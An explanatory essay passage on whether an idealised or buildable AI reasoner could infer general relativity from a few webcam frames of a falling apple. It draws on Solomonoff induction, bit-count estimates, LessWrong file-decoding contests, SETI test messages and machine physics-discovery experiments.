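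Newton-Cartan theory and ordinary Newtonian gravity predict the same motions for all bodies, so no one could tell them apart from video. Philosophers disagree about whether they are two theories or one. Weatherall (2014), in *Are Newtonian Gravitation and Geometrized Newtonian Gravitation Theoretically Equivalent?*, starts from a theorem that Andrzej Trautman published in 1965. Every solution of Newton's theory corresponds to exactly one curved spacetime, but each of those spacetimes corresponds to many Newtonian solutions, which differ by a uniform gravitational field. Under the philosopher Clark Glymour's criterion, this mismatch makes the theories different. Weatherall replies that physicists already ignore a similar mismatch in electromagnetism, where many potentials describe the same field. If they treat Newton's potential the same way, the theories are equivalent, even though spacetime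 seems to be curved in one and flat in the other.

A room at rest in a uniform gravitational field and a room accelerating through empty space are different situations in Newton's theory but the same situation in Newton-Cartan theory. Two of the table's rival explanations for the apple's motion, the constant push and the accelerating room, may therefore be one hypothesis written in two ways. An ideal reasoner doesn't need to settle this, because it adds up the weights of all the programs that make the same predictions.

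General relativity also has equivalents. *Underdetermination in Classic and Modern Tests of General Relativity*, by Wolf, Sanchioni and Read, discusses two theories in which spacetime is not curved. One replaces curvature with torsion, a kind of twisting. In the other, the length of an arrow changes as it is carried from place to place. In both, gravity behaves like a force that pushes bodies off their straight paths, but the equations of motion are exactly Einstein's, so no test of motion can distinguish the three theories.

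Their most surprising example is Type II Newton-Cartan theory, which physicists obtained by expanding general relativity in powers of 1/c² and keeping the leading terms. Like Newton's theory, it has no finite speed limit, but time can run at different rates in different places. It gives the same values as general relativity for the extra 43 arcseconds a century in the precession of Mercury's orbit, the bending of starlight by the Sun and the slowing of clocks in gravity. It also reproduces the standard models of the expanding universe. Unlike general relativity, it doesn't allow gravitational waves. Wolf and colleagues conclude that physicists ruled it out only when they detected such waves directly, in results published in 2016. That date may be too late, because by the early 1980s astronomers had measured two orbiting stars losing energy at the rate general relativity predicts for gravitational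 waves. But even with the best evidence available in 1919, a reasoner could not have singled out Einstein's theory from the data alone.

The preference for short laws probably helps here. Wolf and colleagues describe the central formula of the Type II theory as cumbersome, while Einstein's is compact. Norton's argument is more relevant to the theories without curvature. He suspects that if philosophers can prove two theories equivalent within a journal article, the two may be one theory in different notations, with some extra structure that represents nothing physical. Knox (2011) also argues that Newton-Cartan theory and the torsion version of general relativity are not worrying cases of underdetermination. This seems right for the apple claim too, since a superintelligence that reached Einstein's equations in the language of torsion would deserve full credit.

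### The odds between Newton and Einstein

The formula for the evidence in a noisy pixel, 0.72(δ/σ)², also works for accelerations. With the relativistic correction over a metre of height as δ and the error of one three-frame clip as σ, the clip provides

0.72 × (1.1 × 10⁻¹⁵ / 0.22)² ≈ 2 × 10⁻²⁹ bits

This is generous, because the apple falls only five centimetres during the clip. The likelihood ratio between Newton's and Einstein's theories differs from 1 only in the 29th decimal place. A reasoner that located the apple thirty times more precisely would get about a thousand times more evidence, which is still negligible. The posterior odds between the two theories are therefore almost exactly equal to the prior odds.

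If general relativity is 10 bits longer, its odds therefore stay at 1 to 1,024. If it is 500 bits longer, they stay at 1 to 2⁵⁰⁰, or about 1 to 10¹⁵⁰. The second case is more realistic, since the difference in a plain programming language is probably hundreds of bits. The constant push is shorter than either theory and predicts the same frames, so general relativity is even less probable.

Whether Einstein's theory would be "under direct consideration" depends on how the reasoner makes its list. Probabilities add up to 1, so at most a thousand hypotheses can each have a probability above one in a thousand. In the 10-bit case, if Newton's theory has most of the probability, Einstein's is among the first thousand or so. A superintelligence could easily consider that many, and the apple claim would be true. In the 500-bit case, as many as 10¹⁵⁰ hypotheses could rank ahead of Einstein's. The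 observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so no physical machine could work through such a list.

The list of candidate theories could in principle be much shorter. The LessWrong writer who put general relativity at a few thousand bits of Python argued that hardly any other theories of that length would fit a video. A sceptic compared this to watching somebody deal a few cards without ever having heard of a 52-card deck. Many explanations would fit, and some would be simpler than the truth. For three frames, the sceptic is right. A constant push might take a hundred bits to program, which leaves thousands of bits for an astronomical number of possible additions too small to see, such as a faint sideways force or a slow change in g. Many of these additions would show in what the LessWrong writer had in mind, which was a few minutes of video or a video that included the night sky.

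But no physicist would list all these laws separately. A reasoner could group them into one entry, "a constant push, plus something too small to see", and then keep a second list of theories that explain why there is a constant push. General relativity might well be on that second list. This is probably the most sensible version of Yudkowsky's claim. In this version, the reasoner keeps general relativity in mind because it would explain the push, not because the frames have made it probable.

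One of titotal's readers defended the claim along these lines. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, Newton's contemporary, objected to absolute space without any new data, and some of his objections sound like Einstein's. A theory with absolute positions needs extra bits to specify where the universe is, and those bits never help to predict anything. This is a fair example of progress by thought alone, but it leads only part of the way to Einstein's relativity. Dropping absolute rest from Newton's theory, and then the difference between uniform gravity and acceleration, leads to Newton-Cartan theory, which still has no speed limit.

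A hypothesis with a tiny posterior can still recover, and the right data can quickly reverse odds of 1 to 2⁵⁰⁰. A hypothesis with a prior of exactly zero can never recover, so Rathmanner and Hutter give every computable hypothesis some weight. Suppose astronomers know how fast Mercury's orbit turns to within one arcsecond a century. A discrepancy of 43 arcseconds then gives 0.72 × 43², or about 1,300 bits, of evidence against Newton's theory with the known planets. Duhem's problem applies here too, because a version of Newton's theory with an extra planet could avoid most of that penalty until astronomers had looked for the planet, Vulcan, and not found it.

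### Apples that were never real

titotal's post shows two pictures, one of an apple and one of grass, and invites readers to think of a way to deduce general relativity from them. Near the end, titotal reveals that neither is a photograph. The apple comes from a computer-generated video and the grass from a project in Blender, a free 3D graphics program, and the code behind them contains neither Newtonian gravity nor general relativity. titotal concludes that deriving general relativity from these pictures is impossible, and that an AI has to consider any physics that somebody could program. A reader added that the AI might be watching a hand-made animation that follows no physics at all.

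Few people would notice if the frames were rendered rather than filmed. René Descartes imagined in the seventeenth century that a powerful demon might be producing all his experiences, and a perfect simulation would be just as hard to rule out. An ordinary rendering is easier to detect, given enough footage, but three frames may not be enough.

Some readers replied that the models of the apple and the grass were drawn by people who live in a world with real apples. One commenter thought a reasoner could in principle reach general relativity from a rendered apple by considering which universes contain minds that would make such a picture, but considered this unlikely.

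The reply is partly right. A picture can contain information about laws that aren't in its software, just as a painting of an eclipse contains information about the Moon. Blender's programmers copied its default gravitational acceleration, 9.81 m/s², from the real Earth. But a copy can't contain more information about the laws than its makers put in. Artists know roughly how apples fall. They don't reproduce corrections of one part in 10¹⁶, so a rendered fall is no better than a filmed one for choosing between Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity.

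Another reader objected that titotal's simulations are much more complicated than physics. Blender is an enormous program, while the laws of physics may fit into two kilobytes. If so, the real world would be the simpler explanation of the picture, which would matter a great deal to an ideal reasoner.

Rough estimates don't support the objection for three frames, because the reasoner needs only the part of the software that draws this scene. A basic ray tracer takes about 35 lines of code, or perhaps 2,000 bits after compression. The apple covers about 2,800 pixels, and at half a bit for each of the three colour samples per pixel, its appearance takes about 4,200 bits. Together, that makes roughly 6,000 bits for a fake apple, not counting the garden, which both hypotheses have to describe. Hutter's conjectured figure for the laws of physics is 16,000 bits, not counting any bridge rules. The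 objection is stronger for long and varied footage.

titotal also argued that simulation makes Occam's razor sharper, because nobody would waste effort on programming general relativity into a falling apple. A reader answered that it makes the razor blunter, since people who run simulations have limited computing power. They seem to have meant different things by simplicity, since a short program need not be a fast one. If the reasoner thinks that somebody built its world, it should expect laws that are cheap to compute, and general relativity is expensive to compute. On this narrow point, titotal's conclusion holds.

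### Worlds that contain camera-makers

A more ambitious reply treats the fact that somebody built the reasoner and the webcam as evidence about the laws of physics. One commenter argued that few possible laws would presumably produce people, and fewer still would produce people who make cameras and then an artificial intelligence. A similar argument is that apples and grass count against a purely Newtonian world because they need chemistry.

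Solomonoff induction gives no extra weight to laws that produce people. Its data are the pixels, and the hypothesis "a red patch moves down the screen" predicts them well without explaining who is watching. To favour those laws, a reasoner would have to add its own existence to the data, or weight each world by how likely it is to contain such a reasoner. Either step is reasonable, but it requires an extra assumption.

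Even with that assumption, the reasoner could infer little about gravity from the existence of a thinking machine. titotal pointed out that powerful AIs could exist in any sufficiently complex simulation, in principle even in the video game Minecraft. The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life is a clearer example. It is a grid of cells, each of which lives or dies according to its present state and the number of its living neighbours, from 0 to 8. Its law is a list of 2 × 9 = 18 yes-or-no answers, so it takes 18 bits, and people have built working computers inside it. If the reasoner knew only that its world could contain a computer, it would find such laws far more probable than ours. It might need a very large number of extra bits to locate a thinking machine in such a world, but it would need extra bits in our universe too.

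The pictures narrow the possibilities, since inhabitants of a grid world would have little reason to film or draw apples. If the reasoner concludes that its builders live among real plants, it can work from chemistry through quantum field theory to general relativity.

But the last step depends on another judgement about simplicity. The reasoner would prefer general relativity because it fits better with the other laws, not because observers exist. As far as anyone knows, plants and people could live just as well in a world with the same chemistry and Newtonian gravity, since relativistic effects at the Earth's surface are less than one part in a billion.

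titotal asked how the AI is supposed to know that it is in the "base level" of reality, when people don't know that about their own universe. The commenter who had raised the argument about chemistry suggested that the reasoner could draw conclusions *conditional* on the frames showing a real world. A reasoner could do this without first settling whether the frames are genuine. It might think it very unlikely that the picture comes from a world of atoms and fields, given how few bits a fake would need, and still consider general relativity the leading theory of gravity if it does.

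## Reading a picture without knowing its format

A video file is a string of bits. A reasoner that receives only the string has to work out that it contains pictures, how long each row is, and which bits record which colour. The rules for decoding the string are part of the bridge rules, so they lengthen any hypothesis about the world in the picture.

The people in *That Alien Message* have to work out the picture's format before they can do any physics. Their first clue is that the first 32 bits differ from the next 32 in only 7 places. Two strings of 32 coin tosses differ in 16 places on average, and in 7 or fewer only about once in a thousand tries. The more careful characters still won't call the pattern a message, because that would assume too much about its cause.

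In the 2022 LessWrong thread about inferring physics from one frame, a user called faul_sname argued that a patient programmer could do much the same with an ordinary picture. The main sceptic, anonymousaisafety, wanted to separate decoding a file designed to be decoded from decoding one in an arbitrary format, and accepted that people could do the first but doubted that they could do the second (*All of anonymousaisafety's Comments + Replies*).

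### Finding the grid

Suppose a very small camera with two colour channels produces these 24 numbers:

50 20 52 21 80 10 51 20 51 21 52 20 81 11 50 21 50 20 53 21 80 10 52 20

The reasoner compares each number with the one that comes a fixed distance later, and averages the differences.

| Distance along the list | Average difference |
|---|---|
| 1 | 41 |
| 2 | 11 |
| 3 | 41 |
| 4 | 11 |
| 6 | 9 |
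| 8 | 1 |
| 12 | 10 |

Numbers an even distance apart are much more alike than numbers an odd distance apart, which suggests that the list alternates between two channels. With two channels, the list holds twelve pixels, which could form rows of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 or 12. A row of four pixels takes up eight numbers, and the average difference between numbers eight places apart drops to 1. With rows of four, the first channel is 50 52 80 51 / 51 52 81 50 / 50 53 80 52, and the large numbers form a bright stripe in the third column, whereas with rows of three they are scattered.

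faul_sname's own example was an array of 1,572,864 bytes that nearly repeats every 3 bytes and again every 1,024 triplets. It is probably a picture 1,024 pixels wide and 512 high, with three channels.

The next step is to fit a scene to the pixels. The commenter faul_sname proposed doing this with a ray tracer, adjusting its shapes and lamp until the match stops improving. If the remaining errors form a regular pattern, the model is missing something, and the pattern is a clue to what it is.

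Critics asked where the idea of a projected scene would come from, since people invented ray tracers after they had learned how light travels. faul_sname thought that a flat view of shapes in a higher-dimensional space would be among the first million ideas a mathematically minded alien tried. That seems plausible, though nobody can check it. faul_sname also claimed that a scene plus a table of corrections should take fewer bits than an ordinary compressed picture. This can be tested, and faul_sname conceded that the whole argument fails if the claim is wrong.

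### Compressed files and too many layouts

Real video files don't look like grids because they are compressed, as are JPEG and PNG pictures. Compression removes the repetition that the method depends on. H.264, for example, stores most frames as changes to other frames. Centauri Dreams' *All Your Base Are Belong To Us!* (2021), an article about how aliens might send us computer programs, notes that compressed images would look like random noise to a naive viewer, while uncompressed ones would stand out.

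faul_sname accepted much of this. In faul_sname's view, raw pixel values would be very easy to read and a series of PNG files fairly easy. JPEG would be harder but still within a million guesses. Decoding H.264 might be harder than all the other steps combined, and no intelligence could read a properly encrypted file.

Even an ideal reasoner might fail to read a short compressed clip. A hypothesis that includes a decoder beats treating the clip as noise only if modeling the decoded pictures saves more bits than the decoder takes. Suppose the three frames take 300,000 bits in compressed form and a compact decoder takes 3,000 lines of code, or about 170,000 bits at the rate assumed for the 35-line ray tracer. The model would have to save more than half the bits in a file that is already well compressed. The file size and decoder length are guesses, but they suggest that the reasoner could be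 right to treat the clip as noise. With hours of video, the length of the decoder would hardly matter.

The sceptic also argued that there are too many possible layouts to try. A 64-bit pixel can be divided into three channels in 1,953 ways, into four in 39,711 ways and into five in 595,665 ways. A header of unknown length may also come before the first pixel. The sceptic concluded that not knowing the number of channels alone made the search practically impossible.

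This overstates the difficulty. A picture of 1,280 by 720 pixels has 117 possible row lengths. If we allow up to five channels and about 140 header lengths, there are some ten billion layouts for 64-bit pixels. A computer could test each of them on a thousand pixels in less than a day. Near-repetition reveals the size of a pixel before anyone has to guess how the pixel is divided, so most of that search is unnecessary. Another commenter also replied that a format with 2 bits for red, 54 for green and 5 for blue is very unlikely.

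A smoothness score can't tell a picture from its mirror image, because every pixel keeps the same neighbours, but this ambiguity is only one bit and hardly affects the physics. Gravity and electromagnetism work the same way in a mirror. The only known force that doesn't is the weak nuclear force, which causes some kinds of radioactive decay. Reversing the frames also makes little difference, because the second difference, y₃ − 2y₂ + y₁, stays the same when the first and third frames change places. The reversed clip shows a rising apple that slows down, with the same downward acceleration.

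The sceptic added that there are vastly more possible images than possible scores, so many images must share a score. But the reasoner only has to compare different layouts of a single file, and there are far fewer layouts than possible scores.

### Structure without meaning

The best objection in the thread concerned a megabyte of telemetry, the stream of readings that a machine sends about its own condition. Any common compressor can shrink such a file, so it has structure. A reader might notice that four bytes in every twenty change slowly. But those bytes could hold one number or two, stored as whole numbers or fractions. They could give a pressure in kilopascals or pounds per square inch, or a raw voltage count that can't be interpreted without the sensor's calibration table.

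faul_sname asked whether more data would eventually reveal the meaning. The sceptic thought that it generally wouldn't, because a passive reader can't rule out the remaining interpretations. People who reverse-engineer file formats usually have the software that writes them. They type in a known date or name, save the file and see which bytes change. To work out a camera's format, they photograph a white wall or a checkerboard. A reasoner that only watches an apple can't do any of this.

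The telemetry objection is a serious problem for deducing the physics of light from colours, but a smaller one for deducing how the apple falls. A law of motion holds in any units, so constant acceleration is still constant in pixels per frame squared, and the position of the apple's edge doesn't depend on how the camera converts light into numbers. That conversion does affect brightness and colour. Most cameras apply a curve that brightens dark areas, so a pixel value of 200 doesn't mean twice as much light as a value of 100.

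Another reply was that the dispute is irrelevant to AI. Engineers who train a neural network on images normally decode the files first and give the network raw pixel values, because compressed files would make its task harder. Yudkowsky was writing about an AI that people connect to a webcam, and those people would presumably do the same. The designers would then have given the AI some of the bridge rules, so it would need less evidence. The sceptic didn't expect a real superintelligence to search through layouts either, and thought it would look up the common formats online.

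### The contest of 2022

In June 2022 a LessWrong user tried to settle part of the argument with a contest. Participants had to imagine that a friend at NASA had sent them a file that might come from aliens. They had two weeks to find a short program that would reproduce the 16,760-byte file. They could work together, and they solved it in two days.

The file contained 2,095 numbers. The program that generated them starts with the list 1.3, 2.1, −0.5, reads from the front and adds new numbers at the end. At each step it looks at the next two unread numbers, a and b. If both are between −2 and 2, it reads them both and adds three numbers:

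ab + 1, a − b, b − a

Otherwise the program reads only a and adds a/2. The first pair is 1.3 and 2.1, and 2.1 is too large, so the program adds 0.65. The next pair also contains 2.1, so it adds 1.05. Then it reads −0.5 and 0.65, and adds 0.675, −1.15 and 1.15. It stops after 1,000 steps.

Readers first looked for statistical patterns. Each bit had a 68% chance of matching the bit 64 places earlier, and every eighth byte nearly always had one of four values. One reader interpreted each block of 64 bits as a double-precision number, the standard way for computers to store fractions, and all the results fell between −4 and 4.2. The first few were also suspiciously round. The reader also noticed that many numbers were followed by their negatives.

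Others compared every number with every other and found that the list seemed to refer back to a point about 73% of the way along. This was because the program had written 2,095 numbers by the end but read only 1,546 of them (74%). The winner then noticed that some numbers were exactly half of earlier ones, and used this to work out the rule for pairs. The winning program reproduced the file exactly in about twenty lines. An ordinary zip program had only reduced the file to 59% of its size.

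The organiser counted the result as a point in favour of intelligence but thought the puzzle had been a little too easy. The organiser regretted that the file used a standard human encoding, partly because the story about aliens had led some people to reject the right answer. The file also had no noise, so a number that was half of another was exactly half. And it contained everything the program had ever produced, whereas a photograph samples a tiny part of a much larger system. The encoding also disappointed the sceptic, who had excluded trivial encodings from the original argument.

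The quick solution prompted a much harder puzzle on LessWrong, *Challenge*, subtitled "A Much More Alien Message". The program behind it is about as short as the first puzzle's and uses only whole-number arithmetic, logic and lists, but it takes nearly ten minutes to run on a laptop. The puzzle's author expected nobody to solve it. Nobody had posted a solution in the comments by May 2024, and neither people nor AI models appear to have published one since. Nobody seems to have made a serious attempt with a recent model, so the puzzle may be easier now than the lack of solutions suggests.

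The two puzzles differ mainly in how many steps separate the rule from the output. In the first, every number was a simple function of one or two earlier numbers in the file. In the second, the program probably takes billions of steps, and readers see only its final output. Pixels are more like the second, because an enormous number of physical events separate the laws of physics from the brightness of a patch of apple skin.

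### A photograph in disguise

The test most like the apple example came from anonymousaisafety, who hid a photograph of a bismuth crystal in a file of 2,100,086 bytes. Each of the photograph's 600,000 pixels recorded one colour as a 24-bit number with some random error added. The file stored the pixels in an invented transmission format, which had a preamble, two headers and a check bit after every six bits of data.

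A user called Mateon1 worked out nearly all of the format. The picture was visible even with the bits grouped wrongly and most of the data skipped, which anonymousaisafety had not expected. Mateon1 then found the check bits, the arrangement of the colour filters and the formula for the noise. The format was therefore not a great obstacle, but it was made of parts that engineers on Earth commonly use, and Mateon1 knew what to look for.

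faul_sname had predicted that the best compressors for a file like this would simulate the scene and add a table of corrections. That isn't what happened. A general-purpose compressor that knew nothing about the format reduced the file to 760,584 bytes. Once Mateon1 had removed the packaging, another general-purpose program got it down to 713,248 bytes, and a program written specially for the file reached 712,439, not counting the headers. At least 465,255 of those bytes were noise.

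Mateon1's program described the file format well but contained no useful description of the crystal. Mateon1 thought a three-dimensional model might begin to save space with dozens or hundreds of photographs from different angles, but not with one. An ideal reasoner might find a shorter program than Mateon1 did, but this is the only direct test of faul_sname's claim about scenes, and the result contradicted the claim.

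The test did not include the case that had started the argument. anonymousaisafety had first built a stream of readings from many different sensors, but replaced it with the photograph because anything other than an image seemed impossible to decode.

### Messages meant for strangers

Scientists and artists have run similar tests to prepare for a real signal from space. In April 2016, the astrophysicist René Heller published a pretend message. *Decryption of messages from extraterrestrial intelligence using the power of social media* (Heller, 2018) describes the results. The message had 1,902,341 bits (7 × 359 × 757) and contained seven black-and-white pages. Readers had to work out details such as the senders' height and lifespan and the age of their star system.

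At least 47 teams succeeded, including a student at a junior high school in Kentucky. In *René Heller's SETI Decrypt Challenge*, collinsmark, a physics forum member who solved it in a few hours, advised others to open the file in a web browser and change the width of the window. The picture lines up when the width matches the row length, so this is the smoothness test done by eye. Heller also told participants, as hints, that the message was an image and what its three factors were.

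collinsmark also listed what makes such a message readable. It should contain primers, simple patterns that introduce the notation a step at a time. Its units should come from something that both sides can measure, such as the spectrum of hydrogen or the frequency of the signal itself. A photograph of a lawn has no primer, and nothing in it gives the length of a metre.

Hector Zenil and colleagues developed a method that finds a signal's dimensions automatically. They arrange the bits in many possible shapes, estimate the length of the shortest program that could produce each arrangement, and look for the shape with the lowest estimate. Science News illustrated the problem using the message astronomers sent from the Arecibo radio telescope in 1974. Its 1,679 bits form a picture 23 pixels wide and 73 high, and at any other width it looks random. Because 23 and 73 are prime, there are only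 two rectangles to try. A webcam frame of 307,200 pixels has 78 possible row lengths, which is still very few for a computer.

Extracting a picture from an unknown format can be easier than interpreting it. Smithsonian Magazine's *Could You Decode a Message From Aliens?* describes *A Sign in Space*, a project by the artist Daniela de Paulis. In May 2023 a spacecraft orbiting Mars transmitted a message that de Paulis had composed with a group of artists and scientists. Volunteers extracted the data in about ten days and found patterns of white dots on a black background. A year later, an American father and daughter, Ken and Keli Chaffin, discovered that the dots were the starting state of a cellular automaton. When they ran it, the dots moved into diagrams of five amino acids. Somebody who had never seen a diagram of a molecule would have seen only five clusters of dots, and even the people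 who recognised the diagrams have not agreed on what the message means.

### Noise and unfamiliar objects

Noise would hardly stop a reasoner from finding the grid in an uncompressed photograph. Suppose the camera is so poor that the correlation between neighbouring samples is only 0.01. In a webcam frame of 921,600 samples, chance alone produces correlations of about 0.001, so the right pixel size and row length would still stand out. Noise would have been a bigger obstacle in the 2022 contest, because its solvers relied on round numbers and exact halves, and even a small random error in each number would have hidden both.

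Unfamiliar objects are a bigger problem. Mateon1 and Heller's solvers knew they were making progress when something recognisable appeared on the screen. A reasoner that has never seen an object has to judge its progress by smoothness and description length alone. Zenil's method suggests this is enough to find the shape of the grid, but nobody in these tests discovered an unknown law from a picture.

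For the falling apple, the reasoner could notice that a patch of similar numbers moves down by 20 rows and then by about 31. It could do this without knowing that the numbers record light or that the patch is a solid object. To predict what happens when the patch reaches the green area at the bottom of the picture, it would need to know what the patch is and what the green area is made of.

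## What a machine that can be built could infer

A machine made of chips has to reason one operation after another, so unlike an ideal reasoner with unlimited time, it may not reach every conclusion the frames support. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, a LessWrong essay from 2023, raised this problem soon after titotal's post. Its pseudonymous author, a computer scientist who had worked on AI at Amazon and Google Brain, was willing to assume that three images of an apple contain enough information to discover gravity, but still thought no superintelligence would discover it from them.

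### Can a superintelligence know nothing?

The essayist uses "maximum inference" to mean everything that follows from some data, and argues that a real system may infer far less. For example, a map contains all the information needed to find the shortest route through 200 cities, but there are about 10³⁷² routes to compare. Discovering gravity must also take a series of steps, and even the most efficient series takes time. If a system seems to skip steps, it must have stored the results of earlier work.

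On this view, intelligence consists mostly of stored abstractions. For example, a child first multiplies by repeated addition, then memorises the one-digit table and uses it to multiply larger numbers. A superintelligent mind with no knowledge would then be what the essayist calls "a mathematical impossibility". Giving the machine the right instincts wouldn't help, because instincts are also a form of knowledge, and somebody has to work them out first.

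The argument shows that there is a minimum number of steps, but not that the minimum is large. The essayist concedes in a footnote that the work needed to discover gravity might grow only in proportion to the data. The example of the cities is also weaker than it looks, because a clever search may be much faster than one that checks every route. In 2006 a group of mathematicians found a route through 85,900 points and proved that it was the shortest, using about 136 years of processor time. They did this by ruling out enormous groups of routes at once.

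One reader of the essay replied that in *That Alien Message*, an entire civilisation of very intelligent people works for decades on a few megabytes. That is a good defence of the story, but it makes the apple claim look worse. If a million people studied the first grid for ten years, and each brain did the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second (a figure that could be wrong by a factor of a thousand or more), they would do about 3 × 10²⁹ operations in total. To do as many between the first and third frames of the apple, a machine would need to perform 5 × 10³⁰ operations a second, roughly a billion times as many as the largest AI data centres can.

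The same reader had always taken the apple sentence to describe a theoretical ideal. But Yudkowsky wrote that he expected a superintelligence to fall far short of that ideal, so this defence doesn't fit his text.

A better reply is that a mind can learn a lot without observing the world. In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess and played 44 million games against itself in nine hours. It overtook the strongest existing chess program after about four hours. A reader of the essay asked whether a machine analyzing the three frames could play millions of games of Go against itself, if it happened to come up with the rules. The essayist agreed that it could, but said that millions of games count as a lot of processing.

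Generating games takes processing, and AlphaZero used about 5,000 specialised chips to do it. But a machine can do this processing before anyone turns on the webcam. It could study geometry and differential equations for years and work out how thousands of imaginary worlds behave, without any information about ours. The essayist's contradiction therefore applies only to a completely blank mind. Yudkowsky described his superintelligence as Bayesian and connected to a webcam, but didn't say it was blank.

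Another reader suggested that a superintelligence could keep millions of hypotheses in memory and weigh them all. Engineers already do this with particle filters, programs that track many weighted guesses about something such as a robot's position. Some of the hypotheses would contain correct theories of gravity, and the machine could act on the whole collection without settling on one. The essayist objected that somebody or something has to construct each hypothesis, and that the programs that mastered Go succeeded by considering fewer, better-chosen moves.

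The essayist has the stronger case here, because doubling the list of theories extends it only to theories one bit longer. If general relativity takes hundreds more bits to describe than a constant downward force, extra memory will not put it on the list, and the machine would need a better way of proposing theories.

One commenter doubted that a learner has to start with much knowledge, since human DNA holds less than a gigabyte and people learn from far fewer examples than neural networks do. The essayist agreed that this was surprising but replied that the machinery that turns DNA into a brain may contain more information. Either way, evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce that gigabyte.

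### Why trying every program fails

The simplest way to imitate an ideal reasoner is to run every possible program in order of length and keep those that print the frames. Suppose the right program is 3,000 bits long, which is within the range people have guessed for general relativity. There are 2³⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰³, strings of that length.

A machine that had tested a billion billion programs a second since the Big Bang would have tried about 4 × 10³⁵ of them. That covers every program up to about 118 bits, the length of fifteen characters of text. A machine a thousand times faster would reach only ten bits further. The physicist Seth Lloyd estimated in 2002 that the observable universe can have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ operations. Even if every operation had tested a program, the search would have reached only about 400 bits. Yudkowsky's guess of 500 bits for the laws of physics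 and Hutter's 16,000 are both well beyond that.

Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, examine how past experience can shorten such a search. They start from a method by Levin and Solomonoff that runs programs side by side and gives shorter ones more time. If a program A of length ℓ(A) can solve a problem in time T, this universal search solves it in a time of at most

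2^ℓ(A) × T

For a 10-bit solver, the search takes up to about a thousand times longer than the solver itself, which is tolerable, but for a 3,000-bit solver it takes up to about 10⁹⁰³ times longer.

Solomonoff's remedy was to reuse parts of old solutions, so that the program for a new problem takes fewer bits to specify. Achille and Soatto prove that the greatest possible speed-up depends on the information that past data share with the solution:

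log₂(speed-up) = I(h : D)

Here h is the solution, D is the past data, and I, measured by description length, is the number of bits that D saves in stating h. Each bit saved halves the number of possibilities to search. If a machine's earlier learning contains all but 40 bits of a 3,000-bit solution, about a trillion possibilities remain, and a computer testing a million a second could try them all in under two weeks.

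So a machine can reach a long theory if it already has nearly all the pieces. This also makes experiments on machine discovery hard to judge. When researchers choose the variables and the type of law, they may supply 2,960 of the theory's 3,000 bits, and a success then shows only that the machine could find the last 40.

The theorem also implies that more data from a simple source soon stops helping. Achille and Soatto show that log₂ of the speed-up can't exceed the description length of the process that generated the data. They add that a system with unlimited computing power doesn't need to learn, because it can solve any checkable problem by brute force. They call such a system a savant, and the ideal reasoner is the extreme case.

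These results assume there is a way to check whether a solution is correct, as a computer can check a mathematical proof. Three frames provide a poor check on theories of gravity, because a constant downward push would fit them as well as Einstein's equations. Even an extremely fast search would therefore have no basis for stopping at the correct theory.

Testing a single correct theory can also be impossible. Even when we know a system's rules, the quickest way to find out what it will do may be to apply them step by step. Stephen Wolfram, in *Can AI Solve Science?*, calls this problem computational irreducibility. An apple contains about 10²⁵ atoms, and programs that simulate atoms typically advance in steps of a millionth of a billionth of a second. At one operation per atom per step, simulating the apple from the first frame to the third would take a machine that performs 10¹⁸ operations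 a second about 1,500 times the age of the universe.

Physicists avoid this by treating the apple as one object with one position. A machine could find that shortcut too, but it would then be testing a law about apples, not atoms. This weakens the suggestion that a reasoner could start from the chemistry of apples, work out quantum field theory and reach general relativity from there. Unlike an ideal reasoner, a real machine couldn't check whether a set of atomic laws produces apples, so it would have to assume that it does.

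### Pendulums, rockets and lava lamps

Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson created the Cornell program that LessWrong users argued about in 2009. They tracked the motion of masses on springs, a pendulum and a double pendulum, and gave the program lists of positions and speeds. The program combined these variables into formulas at random, kept those that scored well, and altered and recombined them over many generations. It searched for quantities that stay constant while the system moves. Many such quantities are trivial, so the program also scored each formula on how well it predicted the way one variable changes with another.

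BBC Science Focus' *Would a modern computer be able to derive the equation E=mc2?* credits Schmidt and Lipson's program with finding the conservation of momentum and Newton's second law. The program found energy laws when they supplied speeds, and equations of the form F = ma when they supplied accelerations. It could not choose or change an experiment.

Schmidt and Lipson's program took 30 to 40 hours on 32 processor cores to find a formula for the double pendulum. When they gave it pieces of the formulas it had found for simpler systems, the time fell to seven or eight hours. Those pieces are a small example of stored abstractions. By Achille and Soatto's measure, this speed-up corresponds to about two bits.

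In 2018 Tailin Wu and Max Tegmark at MIT built a program they called an AI physicist. According to BBC Science Focus, it analyzed the motion of a ball bouncing in various simulated worlds, worked out laws for each one and merged some of them into more general theories. It kept earlier theories to try in new worlds. Wu and Tegmark had built in a preference for simple laws and the strategy of dividing a world into regions with a separate law for each. The program received the ball's coordinates directly from the simulation, so it didn't have to find the ball in a picture.

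Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Tegmark removed that help in 2020. They made simulated videos of a rocket moving across a background picture and distorted some of them. They trained a neural network to compress each frame into a few numbers that changed smoothly and predictably, with as little acceleration as possible. Those numbers were the rocket's ordinary horizontal and vertical coordinates, up to a change of axes, even in the distorted videos. A second program then searched for the shortest formulas that described how the coordinates changed, and found the equations of motion.

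This is the early experiment closest to the apple. It suggests that a reasoner doesn't need to know about lenses to discover that something in the picture moves according to a simple law. But the network trained on thousands of frames in which only one object moved. The preference for small accelerations also builds in some physics, because it favours the viewpoints from which Newton's laws look simplest. The system could not experiment, and it recovered laws of motion for a particular force without explaining where the force came from.

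In 2022 Boyuan Chen, Lipson and colleagues asked a more basic question: how many variables does a system have? They trained a network to predict the next frames of videos, then estimated how many independent numbers the network needed to do this. For a double pendulum, which has four variables (the two angles and the speeds at which they change), the estimate was 4.7. The estimates were about 8 for a lava lamp and 24 for a fire, systems whose variables nobody knows. The researchers supplied no physics beyond the assumption that a few numbers determine what happens next.

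Their result was also harder to use. Two of the variables for the double pendulum corresponded loosely to the angles of the arms, but the researchers couldn't interpret the others. Retraining the network gave the same number of variables, but different ones. The network also watched passively, and it needed many clips of each system.

All of these programs found laws whose effects were plainly visible in their data. As BBC Science Focus points out, to discover E = mc², a machine would have to see objects behaving according to special relativity, for example in a simulation where an object's mass appears to grow with its speed. Falling apples show no visible relativistic effects.

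### Orbits without gravity

Newton found one law behind many different orbits. Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a neural network would do the same. They trained a transformer, the kind of network behind modern chatbots, on simulated planets moving around stars. It received the planets' positions as a sequence of symbols and learned to predict the next positions. It could not run experiments, and the researchers gave it no information about forces.

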